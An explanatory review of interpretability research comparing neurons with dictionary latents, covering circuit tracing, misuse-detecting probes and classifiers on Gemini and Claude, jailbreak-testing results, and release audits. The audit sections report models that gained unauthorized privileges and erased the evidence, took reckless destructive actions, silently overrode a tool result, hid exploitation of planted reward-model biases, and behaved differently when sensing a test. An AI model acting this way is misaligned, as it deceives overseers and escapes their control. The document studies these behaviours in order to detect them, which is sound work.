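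Fluent descriptions can mislead, because a language model can write a plausible account of almost anything. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly require the description to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods, such as changing the prompt. A latent is harder to read than a description but easier to check, since anyone can look up when it fires and what happens without it.

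The benchmark is closer to a fair test of discovery than any of the detection comparisons, because someone planted an answer that the investigator didn't know. The same test could settle much of the argument about dictionaries if equally capable investigators studied the same models using latents, neurons, written descriptions, or only the model's responses.

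## Ablation and circuit tracing with neurons and with latents

Detection and steering usually test one unit or a small group at a time. But a model's answer comes from many units that feed into one another, so researchers also look for circuits, which are sets of connected units that together produce a particular behaviour. Sparse dictionaries seemed well suited to this because, if neurons mix unrelated features, a circuit built from latents should be smaller and easier to read than one built from neurons. According to Arora and colleagues, recent work on circuits had not checked this assumption against the neurons' own activations.

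### How researchers score a circuit

A common test is subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", a model should prefer "have" to "has". Let $m$ be the model's score for the right verb form minus its score for the wrong one. To test a circuit $C$, researchers ablate every unit outside it, usually with mean ablation, and measure how much of $m$ survives. They then do the reverse, ablating the circuit and leaving everything else alone:

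$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\overline C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)} .$$

Here $M$ is the whole model, $\overline C$ is everything outside the circuit, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit ablated. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

Suppose $m$ is 4 for the whole model and 0 with every unit ablated. If $m$ is 3.6 for the circuit alone, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.9. If $m$ is 0.4 for the rest of the model, the circuit's completeness is 0.1.

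The two measures can conflict when a model has a backup component. Suppose two neurons both detect a plural subject, and either is enough to produce "have". A circuit with only one of them has a faithfulness of 1, but its completeness is also 1, because the other neuron is still enough to produce "have" when the circuit is removed.

### Estimating which units matter

The most direct way to find the important units is to change them one at a time. A researcher runs the model on a partner sentence, "The secretary near the cars", copies one neuron's activation from there into the original run, and sees how far $m$ falls. In Llama 3.1 8B this would take more than 450,000 runs for every token in the sentence. Researchers therefore estimate all the effects at once from the gradient, which measures how fast $m$ changes as a unit's activation $v$ changes:

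$$\text{attribution} = \big(v(x)-v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v},$$

where $x$ is the original sentence and $x'$ its partner. The circuit is then the $k$ units with the highest attributions.

This estimate is exact only if $m$ is linear in $v$. Suppose $m = \text{ReLU}(v-1)$, and $v$ is 2 on the original sentence and 0 on its partner. Copying in the partner's activation lowers $m$ from 1 to 0, but the gradient at $v=2$ is 1, so the estimate is a drop of 2. The integrated gradients method averages the gradient over points between the two activations. In this example, the gradient is 0 over half of the range and 1 over the other half, so the average is ½ and the estimate is a drop of 1, which is correct. However, each point requires its own backward pass through the model, and the results can be noisy in deep models.

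Relevance patching (RelP), which Jafari and others developed at the same time as Arora and colleagues, needs only one backward pass. The model runs normally, but the gradient calculation treats attention patterns, normalization factors and the factor $1/(1+e^{-z})$ in Swish as constants. The remaining operations are linear, except for the product inside each gated neuron.

That product would count the same effect twice. For the earlier neuron with $x_{\text{gate}}=3$, $x_{\text{in}}=2$ and an activation of about 5.7, the calculation would credit 5.7 to whatever fed the gate and another 5.7 to whatever fed the input, for a total of twice the neuron's activation. RelP halves the gradient at each such product, so the total credit stays correct from layer to layer.

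### Circuits made of latents

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built circuits from the latents of sparse autoencoders. They considered neurons and attention heads too polysemantic for many practical uses of a circuit. One such use, mentioned earlier, was removing a bias from a classifier. People looked through the classifier's latents and ablated those unrelated to its task.

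A circuit of latents also has to account for the part of each activation that the dictionary doesn't reconstruct, $x - \hat x$. Adding this error term back keeps the model's behaviour unchanged, but it gives the circuit a node that nobody can interpret. If a circuit's influence ran mostly through error terms, it could be perfectly faithful while explaining almost nothing. Error terms also make circuits of latents look smaller in size comparisons, since one error term in Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream holds 4,096 numbers but counts as a single node.

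Leaving out an SAE's reconstruction error worsens the model's performance. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time at a single layer usually made a model perform like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of its compute. Performance may drop further when a circuit spans several layers, because it needs several SAEs.

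Anthropic's attribution graphs, published in 2025, trace influence from the model's answer back through the latents of cross-layer transcoders to the words of the prompt. Each graph covers a single prompt, with the attention patterns and normalization factors held fixed, and includes error terms for whatever the transcoders miss. Lindsey and others asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had groups of latents for Dallas, for Texas and for saying a capital, all leading to "Austin", so the model seemed to identify the state on the way to the answer.

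Arora and colleagues point out that Anthropic never reported running the same tracing method with neurons in place of transcoder latents. For its comparison, Anthropic selected neurons by how active they were, which may have little to do with how much they affect the answer. So nobody knew how much the transcoders had added.

### Subject-verb agreement with 200 neurons

Arora and colleagues made that comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, using the subject-verb agreement benchmark of Marks and colleagues. The benchmark has four sentence patterns, ranging from "The parents" to "The athlete that the managers like". For each pattern, they used 300 sentence pairs to choose the circuit's units and 40 other pairs to test the circuit. The candidate units were neurons, MLP outputs, attention outputs, residual stream coordinates, and latents from published SAEs for each of these except neurons.

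The largest improvement came from using the neurons' activations instead of the MLP output coordinates that earlier comparisons had treated as neurons. This made circuits of the same quality about 100 times smaller.

The difference makes sense because each neuron writes a vector that generally spreads over all 4,096 output coordinates. If one neuron carries "the subject is plural", a circuit of neurons needs one entry to keep that information, while a circuit of output coordinates may need thousands. Consistent with this explanation, neurons had more extreme attribution scores than output coordinates, so a few neurons could account for more of the effect. The important neurons were also spread throughout the model, whereas the important output coordinates were nearly all in the last two layers.

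With integrated gradients, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than latents, but RelP closed this gap. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, counting a neuron separately at each token where it mattered. RelP helped SAEs on MLP outputs only slightly and SAEs on the residual stream not at all, so neurons caught up partly because the method suits them, and a better method for latents could change the ranking again. The choice of attribution method matters less for larger units. On a benchmark of circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP layers, RelP and a simpler gradient method both had an average error of 0.08.

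The result also held when Arora and colleagues chose the circuit without partner sentences, which matters because researchers often can't write a matching partner sentence for the behaviour they want to study. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, neurons again gave far smaller circuits than MLP outputs did, and these were nearly as small as the circuits made of latents.

Two hundred neurons are enough to choose between two forms of a verb, which is a much easier task than predicting a word. Mean ablation makes it easier still, because an average over similar sentences preserves what they have in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next. The attention layers also keep running. The experiment therefore shows that distinguishing singular from plural can take as few neurons as latents. A model uses this distinction constantly and may well have neurons dedicated to it.

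A short list of neurons is useful only if people can interpret them. Arora and colleagues examined a circuit of 500 neurons for sentences like the one about secretaries, and found that neurons in different layers had different, understandable roles. Neurons in the middle layers, active at the subject and the word after it, mostly represented whether the noun was plural. For example, neuron 4140 in layer 17 fires on plural nouns in several languages. Neurons in the last few layers, active just before the verb, represented which form the verb should take.

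The automatic labels were often less helpful. The positive side of neuron 12056 in layer 19 had a label about the token "podem", which is Portuguese for "they can". People who looked at the activating text saw plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese on that side, and plural subjects in English on the negative side. Someone working only from the labels would probably have missed the neuron's connection to English grammar.

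### The Texas circuit in neurons

To see whether neurons could reproduce a more interesting circuit, Arora and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 questions about state capitals, including the one about Dallas. They kept each neuron whose attribution was at least 0.5% of the total score of the five most likely next tokens. For the Dallas question, this left 257 neurons, and they picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Lindsey and others had found the same groups with transcoders in a different model.

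Picking 23 of the 257 neurons by their descriptions makes such a match easier to find, so the steering results are better evidence than the match. Arora and colleagues multiplied the activations in each group by a factor between $-4$ and 4. Every group except "state" could change the model's top answer, and the changes fitted the labels. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for instance, the model named the capital of another state.

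They also multiplied the activation of a single neuron from the "say a capital" group by values from 0 to 2 on all 50 questions. In most of the questions, changing this one neuron was enough to switch the top answer from the capital to the state, so a single neuron can evidently have a large and understandable effect.

The connections between neurons are harder to read than the neurons. In a test on the agreement benchmark, Arora and colleagues started with the 1,000 most important neurons and kept only the strongest connections. They needed about 100,000 connections to retain over 80% faithfulness. They say that even the list of neurons in a reasonably complete circuit is too long for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers need good ways to group neurons.

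### Different examples, different neurons

Faithfulness and completeness don't show whether a model uses the same circuit each time it does a task, or whether it also uses that circuit for other tasks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured both in five models on six tasks, such as addition, Boolean logic and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they defined the example's circuit as the 10% of units with the highest attributions. The task's circuit was the units that appeared in at least half of the example circuits. They calculated how much of each example's circuit belonged to the task's circuit, and compared the damage to a task from ablating its own circuit with the damage from ablating other tasks' circuits.

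| Unit | Share of an example's circuit that recurs | Extra accuracy lost when a task's own circuit is removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLP layers | 78–89% | 0.7–5.4 points |
| Single neurons | 4–5% | 27–29 points |

The ranges cover two attribution methods, integrated gradients and RelP. Circuits made of heads and layers are nearly the same across examples, but also across tasks, so removing the circuit for addition damages most other tasks about as much as it damages addition. Circuits made of neurons are specific to a task, but few of the neurons recur across examples.

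Part of the inconsistency probably comes from the size of these circuits. Each example's circuit contains 10% of the model's neurons, or 23,000 to 35,000. That is over a hundred times as many as Arora and colleagues needed for agreement, and many of them may hardly affect the answer. But reuse was still low when Li and Subramani kept only the top 1%, so size can't be the whole explanation. Removing the neurons that did recur reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of random neurons, by a margin of about half the model's original accuracy.

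We should also expect some inconsistency if neurons are fairly specific. The "Texas" neurons belong in the circuit for a question about Dallas, but not in the circuit for one about Chicago, which should contain neurons for Illinois. The "say a capital" neuron belongs in both. The computation follows the same series of roles (city, state, capital) in each question, but different neurons fill them. Averaging over many questions keeps only the neurons that have the same role in all of them. Li and Subramani suggest that researchers may need to define a circuit as something that varies across inputs, and grouping neurons by role would be one way to do so.

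Latents don't solve this problem, at least in Gemma 2 2B. When Li and Subramani built circuits from the model's Gemma Scope latents, the latents were only slightly more consistent than neurons. Removing a task's own circuit caused extra damage equal to 28.3% of the original accuracy for latents and 29.7% for neurons.

The choice of attribution method can also change a circuit more than the choice of task does. Integrated gradients and RelP found circuits of attention heads and MLP layers that had an average overlap of 0.23 for the same task, where 1 means identical and 0 means nothing in common. Circuits that integrated gradients found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Anyone who reports a circuit for a task should therefore say which method found it, and preferably check it with another.

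### One output vector, many triggers

The texts that activate the "John" neuron described earlier seem like an arbitrary mixture, but password cracking and the Gospels are both contexts in which a model might predict "John". The neuron's output vector is fixed, so in any context it can only push the residual stream forwards or backwards along one line. Shone and Dunlap therefore describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector".

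Every neuron has a single output vector, but that doesn't show that each neuron has a single meaning. The vector could be the sum of a direction for cats and a direction for cars. The neuron would then add some "car" to the residual stream whenever it fired on a cat, and later layers would have to remove it or work despite it. If superposition explains mixed neurons, such outputs should be common.

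In the first part of *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability*, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This would make connections much easier to interpret. In the example from *Zoom In*, the weight that could stand for 25 connections would stand for only five if the first neuron's output had a single meaning.

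To find out what an output vector means, they used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. An older method, the logit lens, multiplies a vector from the middle of the model by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens it favours. That assumes the stream's directions mean the same in the middle of the model as at the end. The J-lens instead estimates what the later layers will do to the vector. For each layer $\ell$ it uses the matrix

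$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

which gives the average change in the final residual stream at token $t'$ per small change in the stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. The average covers 1,000 prompts, every token $t$ in them, and every $t'$ from $t$ onwards. Multiplying an output vector by $J_\ell$ and then by the unembedding matrix gives each token in the vocabulary a score.

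For example, suppose the stream has two dimensions and the model's score for "John" is the final stream's component along $(0, 1)$. A neuron in a middle layer adds $(1, 0)$, so the logit lens gives "John" a score of 0. If the later layers on average turn $(1, 0)$ into $(0.2, 0.9)$, the J-lens gives "John" a score of 0.9.

Averaging over many prompts separates the words a vector generally makes more likely from those it leads to in one context. When the prompt asks for a capital, a vector for Texas makes the model output "Austin". Over a thousand varied prompts, that effect should mostly average out, leaving words about Texas.

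The lens has directions only for concepts that are single tokens, so it could miss a neuron's second concept if that concept had no one-word name. Its readings are too noisy to interpret in roughly the first third of a model's layers. It also can't describe most of the model's features well, because they have more to do with processing the text than with anything the model might say. The 1% figure is therefore best supported for neurons in the middle and later layers whose effect people can put into words.

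Later versions of the lens remove some of the noise. In October 2026 Anthropic described the J++ lens, which sorts the activations at each layer into clusters and estimates a separate matrix for each cluster. It then combines the matrices using learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings.

Shone and Dunlap tested two other objections to using neurons. The first was that representations change from layer to layer, which would make neurons at different depths hard to compare. When Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. The second was that models spread facts over many neurons. Making a model get a fact wrong did usually require changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so people could still understand how the model recalled it.

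### Removing the weak activations

Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire tested how much the behaviour of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, depends on strongly active neurons. Each MLP layer in such a model contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. On every token, the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the chosen experts to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

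If ten times the training compute lowers the loss by 11%, as in the earlier example, a rise of 2.9% is like losing a little over 40% of the compute. Using the dictionary of 16 million latents to replace the activations at just one layer of GPT-4 was like losing 90%. The comparison is rough, because the models differ and Tigges and colleagues kept 320 neurons in each layer's chosen experts. Still, removing weak neurons seems to damage a model less than replacing its activations with latents. The average loss over ordinary text can hide greater damage to particular skills, though. Reasoning seems to have been one such skill, since Tigges and colleagues describe restoring it by bringing back one class of activations.

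To find out what the strong activations do, they then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, in many different contexts. They grouped the results into modes, or distinct jobs the neuron does in the computation. Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One exception is a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes, possibly because "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "ado". As with the jobs in Cammarata's audit, someone still has to decide how different two modes must be to count as separate.

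The descriptions distinguished a neuron's passages from random text with 95% accuracy, and they also passed a harder test. Tigges and colleagues ablated a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, then had a language model predict the neuron's strong activations token by token from its description alone. Putting the predicted activations into the ablated model repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired this way. A description as broad as "ships" for the *Titanic* neuron would do badly on this test, because it would predict strong activations on many tokens where the neuron is inactive.

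### How many neurons a token needs

All of Goodfire's figures on sparsity come from one model. inneratom-ai repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, 17 of them dense models without experts. For each model, the study allowed the loss to rise by the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons the model had to keep on each token.

In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so it needed about 20 times as many on each token.

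| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

None of these dense models came near the 7.8% that Goodfire's model had kept. One reason is that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert, which processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched and out of the count. They kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts. If the shared expert has about 500 neurons, then including it gives

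$$\frac{320+500}{4096+500} \approx 18\%,$$

which matches the figure that inneratom-ai reports for Goodfire's own rule. Ranking the shared expert's neurons together with the others, and so allowing the weak ones among them to go too, brings the share down to 12%. That is still sparser than any of the Gemma 3 models, but it isn't 7.8%.

The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. In mixture-of-experts models, an expert's neurons tend to activate most strongly on a few distinct tokens, possibly only because the router sends similar tokens to the same expert. To check this in two of the models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. It hasn't run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

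These results are compatible with the claim that a typical neuron has one main function, but they are relevant to Potts's objection that someone would still have to work out how the neurons combine. Nobody can read 286,000 descriptions for every token, however good each one is. Preserving everything about a prediction takes far more neurons than preserving a choice between "have" and "has", so neurons look much more practical for explaining one behaviour than a whole model.

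It isn't clear that latents would do any better. A dictionary describes one layer with perhaps a hundred active latents, but its reconstruction error raises the loss, usually by much more than 2.9% if Bushnaq's estimate is typical. A fair comparison would replace the MLP activations in every layer of one model with latents, keep the loss within the same limit, and count the latents needed per token. Neither Goodfire nor inneratom-ai has reported that number.

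## Reading the activations of production models

Most of the evidence so far comes from small or open models, on tasks that researchers designed for their experiments. Google DeepMind and Anthropic also read the activations of models that the public uses. Both use probes to catch misuse, and Anthropic's auditors inspect latents and written descriptions of activations before a model's release.

### Screening prompts to Gemini

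A second language model can check every prompt for misuse, but it may cost as much to run as the model it protects. A probe adds very little cost because the protected model has already computed the activations. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Running a probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as prompting a language model.

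The researchers trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then tested them on other kinds of prompts, including some that contained whole code repositories and averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | False alarms on ordinary long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
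| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax probe | 9.5% | 0.0% | 20.9% | 82.1% |
| Rolling-window probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, given instructions | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |

Averaging dilutes a short request in a long prompt, as in the earlier example of one important token among 100. MultiMax instead adds up the highest readings along several learned directions, which catches the request but makes accidental high readings a bigger problem in long prompts. If each harmless token has a one in a million chance of a high reading, the chance of a false alarm is 0.1% for a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 59% for one of 900,000. (Other probes that used MultiMax had false alarm rates from 2% to 44% on long prompts, so the details of training matter a lot.)

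The rolling-window probe is a compromise. It computes an attention-weighted average over every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest:

$$\text{score} = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j},$$

where $v_j$ is the reading at token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ its attention weight. One stray token now has less influence, and the rest of the prompt can't dilute a real request. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

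Kramár and colleagues compared the classifiers' overall performance using a weighted error that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. The rolling-window probe's error was 2.64%, against 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.71% for the smaller Flash Lite. Another of their probes had an error of 2.50%, worse than both Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although they write that it outperformed all the language models. It is fairer to say that the probe was comparable to Flash at a tiny fraction of the cost, except on multi-turn attacks, where it missed about twice as many.

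The probe also raised false alarms on 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, or 7,000 in every million. A cascade reduces this problem by using the probe's result in clear cases and sending uncertain ones to a language model. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars are wide. These rates come from test sets, not live use. Kramár and colleagues say the findings informed the probes Google now runs on Gemini.

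### Anthropic's two-stage filter

Anthropic uses a similar cascade to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an earlier system without probes, which added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade whose first stage is a linear probe. The probe uses the activations of every layer, because probes on fewer layers did worse, and gives a score after each token of the conversation.

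The training labels cover whole exchanges, which causes a problem. Suppose a harmful exchange and a harmless one begin with the same paragraph. Ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% on that paragraph, although nothing in it is harmful. So the training loss gives token $t$ the weight

$$w_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}},$$

where $z_t$ is the probe's output before the sigmoid, averaged over the last 16 tokens. A token with an output of 4 counts about 3,000 times as much as one with $-4$, so the probe can rate the shared opening harmless at almost no cost. A confident false alarm, on the other hand, gets a very large weight.

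In December 2025 the team ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, which recorded decisions without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system then combined the probe's score with the classifier's. It would have refused 0.05% of traffic, or fewer than 1% of the exchanges the probe flagged.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compare this 0.05% with the original design's 0.38%. But their newer version of that design refused only 0.073%, and a two-stage system without a probe refused 0.036%. The probe's clear advantage is that it used an eighth as much compute as the two-stage system.

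Evidence that the probe also made the system harder to defeat is weaker. In 198,000 attempts, paid testers found one serious vulnerability, meaning a method that got harmful detail on more than five of eight test questions. They had found five in 569,000 attempts on the two-stage system. At that rate, testers would find one or none in 198,000 attempts nearly half the time.

On a fixed set of past attacks, averaging the outputs of the probe and a small classifier worked better than using either alone or combining two classifiers, apparently because the probe made different mistakes. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests, which would happen if its direction partly tracked whether a request was about chemistry or biology. Correlated properties like this also skew probes in small experiments.

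### Latents in release audits

Latents should help in release audits, because auditors often start with a transcript of strange model behavior and little idea what caused it. *White-Box Interpretability*, an online digest of Anthropic's methods for auditing Claude Mythos Preview, describes an SAE trained on activations from about two-thirds of the way through the model. The auditors used gradient attributions to find the latents that affected the output. These latents had labels such as "security bypass", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

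Readers can easily infer too much from the labels given to latents. A latent labeled "avoiding suspicion" may fire on any text about concealment, so it should be active in any model that understands that the code it is writing will hide a file. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions for a user, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware these are transgressive. Active latents could support the claim that the model represents the action as breaking a rule. To find out whether that representation affects what the model does, auditors would have to change the latents and run the task again.

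One case from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 shows how latents can provide information that a transcript lacks. A user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the auditors had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Judging from the transcript alone, the model could have misread the tool's output or corrected it.

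Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe an attribution graph in which latents for "ends with 91" were already active while the model read the problem, so the model had worked out the answer before it called the tool. When it wrote its reply, its attention heads drew more strongly on this early answer than on the tool's result. The graph is an estimate for one prompt and doesn't show how often the model ignores tool results for this reason.

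Anthropic now also scores internal states across whole sets of transcripts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the procedure in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge model scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. Of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, 43% scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

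cheema objects that the card hardly estimates how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. That is a serious gap, since the score is supposed to identify cases where awareness shaped a choice. If the model behaves better when it represents the situation as a test, the audit results are too favourable, and the 43% doesn't tell us by how much. Auditors could steer against the awareness and repeat the tests. Anthropic's auditors had steered Opus 4.6 in this way, using directions computed from prompts that did or didn't mention testing.

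### Replacing latents with a description

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders (NLAs), introduced in May 2026, use ordinary text in place of latents. As mentioned earlier, each consists of two copies of the model under study:

- The **verbalizer** receives a prompt asking it to describe an activation. One token of the prompt is a placeholder, and the activation, rescaled, takes the place of that token's embedding. The verbalizer then writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
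- The **reconstructor** has only the layers up to the one that the activation came from. It receives the description and nothing else, and a learned linear map turns its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original.

With $h$ for the activation, $z$ for the description and $R(z)$ for the rebuilt activation, training minimizes the average of $\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2$. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained,

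$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word. Both models therefore train first on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which was instructed to describe what a language model reading the text would be "thinking about", so the descriptions start out as one language model's guesses about another. This initial training raises the explained variance to 0.3–0.4.

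The verbalizer and reconstructor are then trained together. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, but the verbalizer needs reinforcement learning, because a gradient can't pass back through a choice of words. For the open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training favours those that lead to smaller reconstruction errors. If four descriptions give errors of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the first becomes more likely and the last less likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model helps keep the text readable. The finished NLAs explained 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

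### Descriptions in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6

The most convincing result from the Opus 4.6 audit concerns early versions of the model that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In five such transcripts, the descriptions mentioned the language of the coming answer long before the model used it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. The auditors suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response still in the original language, and they later found such examples in the training data.

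The training data is independent evidence, so the explanation doesn't depend on trusting the NLA. It's still hard to say how much the NLA contributed, because nobody ran the same investigation without it. Someone with only the transcripts might have had the same idea. Published cases are also the ones that worked, and we can't estimate from a handful of them how often a description misleads auditors.

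Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions capture something the model uses. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a system prompt that offered a reward for even ones. The model usually replied with an even number and didn't mention the reward. They edited the descriptions to say that even numbers carried a penalty, rebuilt activations from the original and edited text, and added the difference to the model's activations at one token. This increased the share of odd answers more than adding a random vector did. The edit didn't include the word "odd", so the vector wasn't simply promoting that word. But the model's behaviour in this test is fragile, and the experiment doesn't seem to replicate on the public version.

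To measure awareness of being tested, the researchers sampled 50 random tokens from the responses in each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned an evaluation. More than 5% of transcripts showed awareness on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test in its output. Only 2 of 50 coding transcripts from real use showed awareness, and both were about designing evaluations. Measured awareness rose or fell as expected when the researchers steered the model, and tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic.

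The percentages mean little on their own because they depend on how many descriptions are checked per transcript. If each description had a one in a thousand chance of wrongly mentioning a test, 50 of them would flag about 5% of transcripts, and 500 would flag nearly 40%. The method also misses cases. In a test where the model could resort to blackmail, the model said it suspected a test more often than the NLA detected its suspicion, and even descriptions of tokens next to such a statement didn't mention a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

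Auditors have since used NLAs on other models. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes a case in which an early version of Claude Mythos Preview gained privileges it shouldn't have had and then removed the evidence. The NLA descriptions called the clean-up an attempt to avoid detection, which a reader of the transcript would probably have suspected. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.8, descriptions mentioned a grader that appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. That finding adds much more to the transcript than the first one does, but it is also much harder to check.

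### Searching for a planted objective

The auditing benchmark mentioned earlier uses a model with a planted objective. Marks and others at Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on fake documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by the reward models that score chatbots during training. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide this. Investigators had to discover that the model was knowingly exploiting the biases.

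Bricken and others found that AI agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the fake documents, but failed with an SAE trained on data without those documents. The SAE may therefore have helped mostly by letting the agents search the training data, in which case an ordinary search would do the same job.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their own version with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator, and trained both the SAE and the NLA on generic text. SAEs didn't reliably help in any condition. They gave the agents latents for single biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected the biases. The NLA helped agents whether they had no access to the training data or could search all of it, though it didn't help them find significantly more of the individual biases.

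Searching the pretraining data, which contained the fake documents, was also very effective. Agents that could search only this data often searched for "reward model" and found the study almost at once. The NLA gave them no advantage. Agents that could search all the training data did worse because they mostly searched the later stages.

Two choices complicate the comparison. First, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues extended the earlier grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, which they thought the old rules undervalued. Second, they built the NLA from the misaligned model itself, so the verbalizer had already learned about the Oxford study and might have produced the reference to it from that knowledge rather than from the activation. Descriptions from an NLA at a later layer included specific biases but not reward models, which suggests that the activation matters.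 Building the verbalizer from the original Haiku 3.5 would test this more directly.

The planted objective also came from documents that named it, so the model already had words for it. A goal that emerged during training without such documents might be much harder to describe. A model trained to hide a single word is a simpler case. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of such models and had an NLA describe the difference, which revealed the hidden word for most of the models.

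### Fluent descriptions that are false

NLA descriptions often contain false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a particular chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were true more often than specific details, and that statements which recurred at several nearby tokens were more reliable. But this kind of check works only for statements about the text, not for statements about what the model is thinking, which auditors care about most.

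In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out that a sentence can identify an activation while describing it wrongly. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "Danish" whenever the activation represented Norwegian, and the reconstructor learned the same substitution. The reconstructor would then recover the activation exactly from a description that named the wrong language.

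Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the two models weren't relying on odd wording or word order. The Danish code would go undetected in all these tests, however, because a good paraphrase keeps the word "Danish". They also deleted one statement at a time and measured the reconstruction error. Deleting true statements increased the error more on average, but the results were too noisy to judge individual statements.

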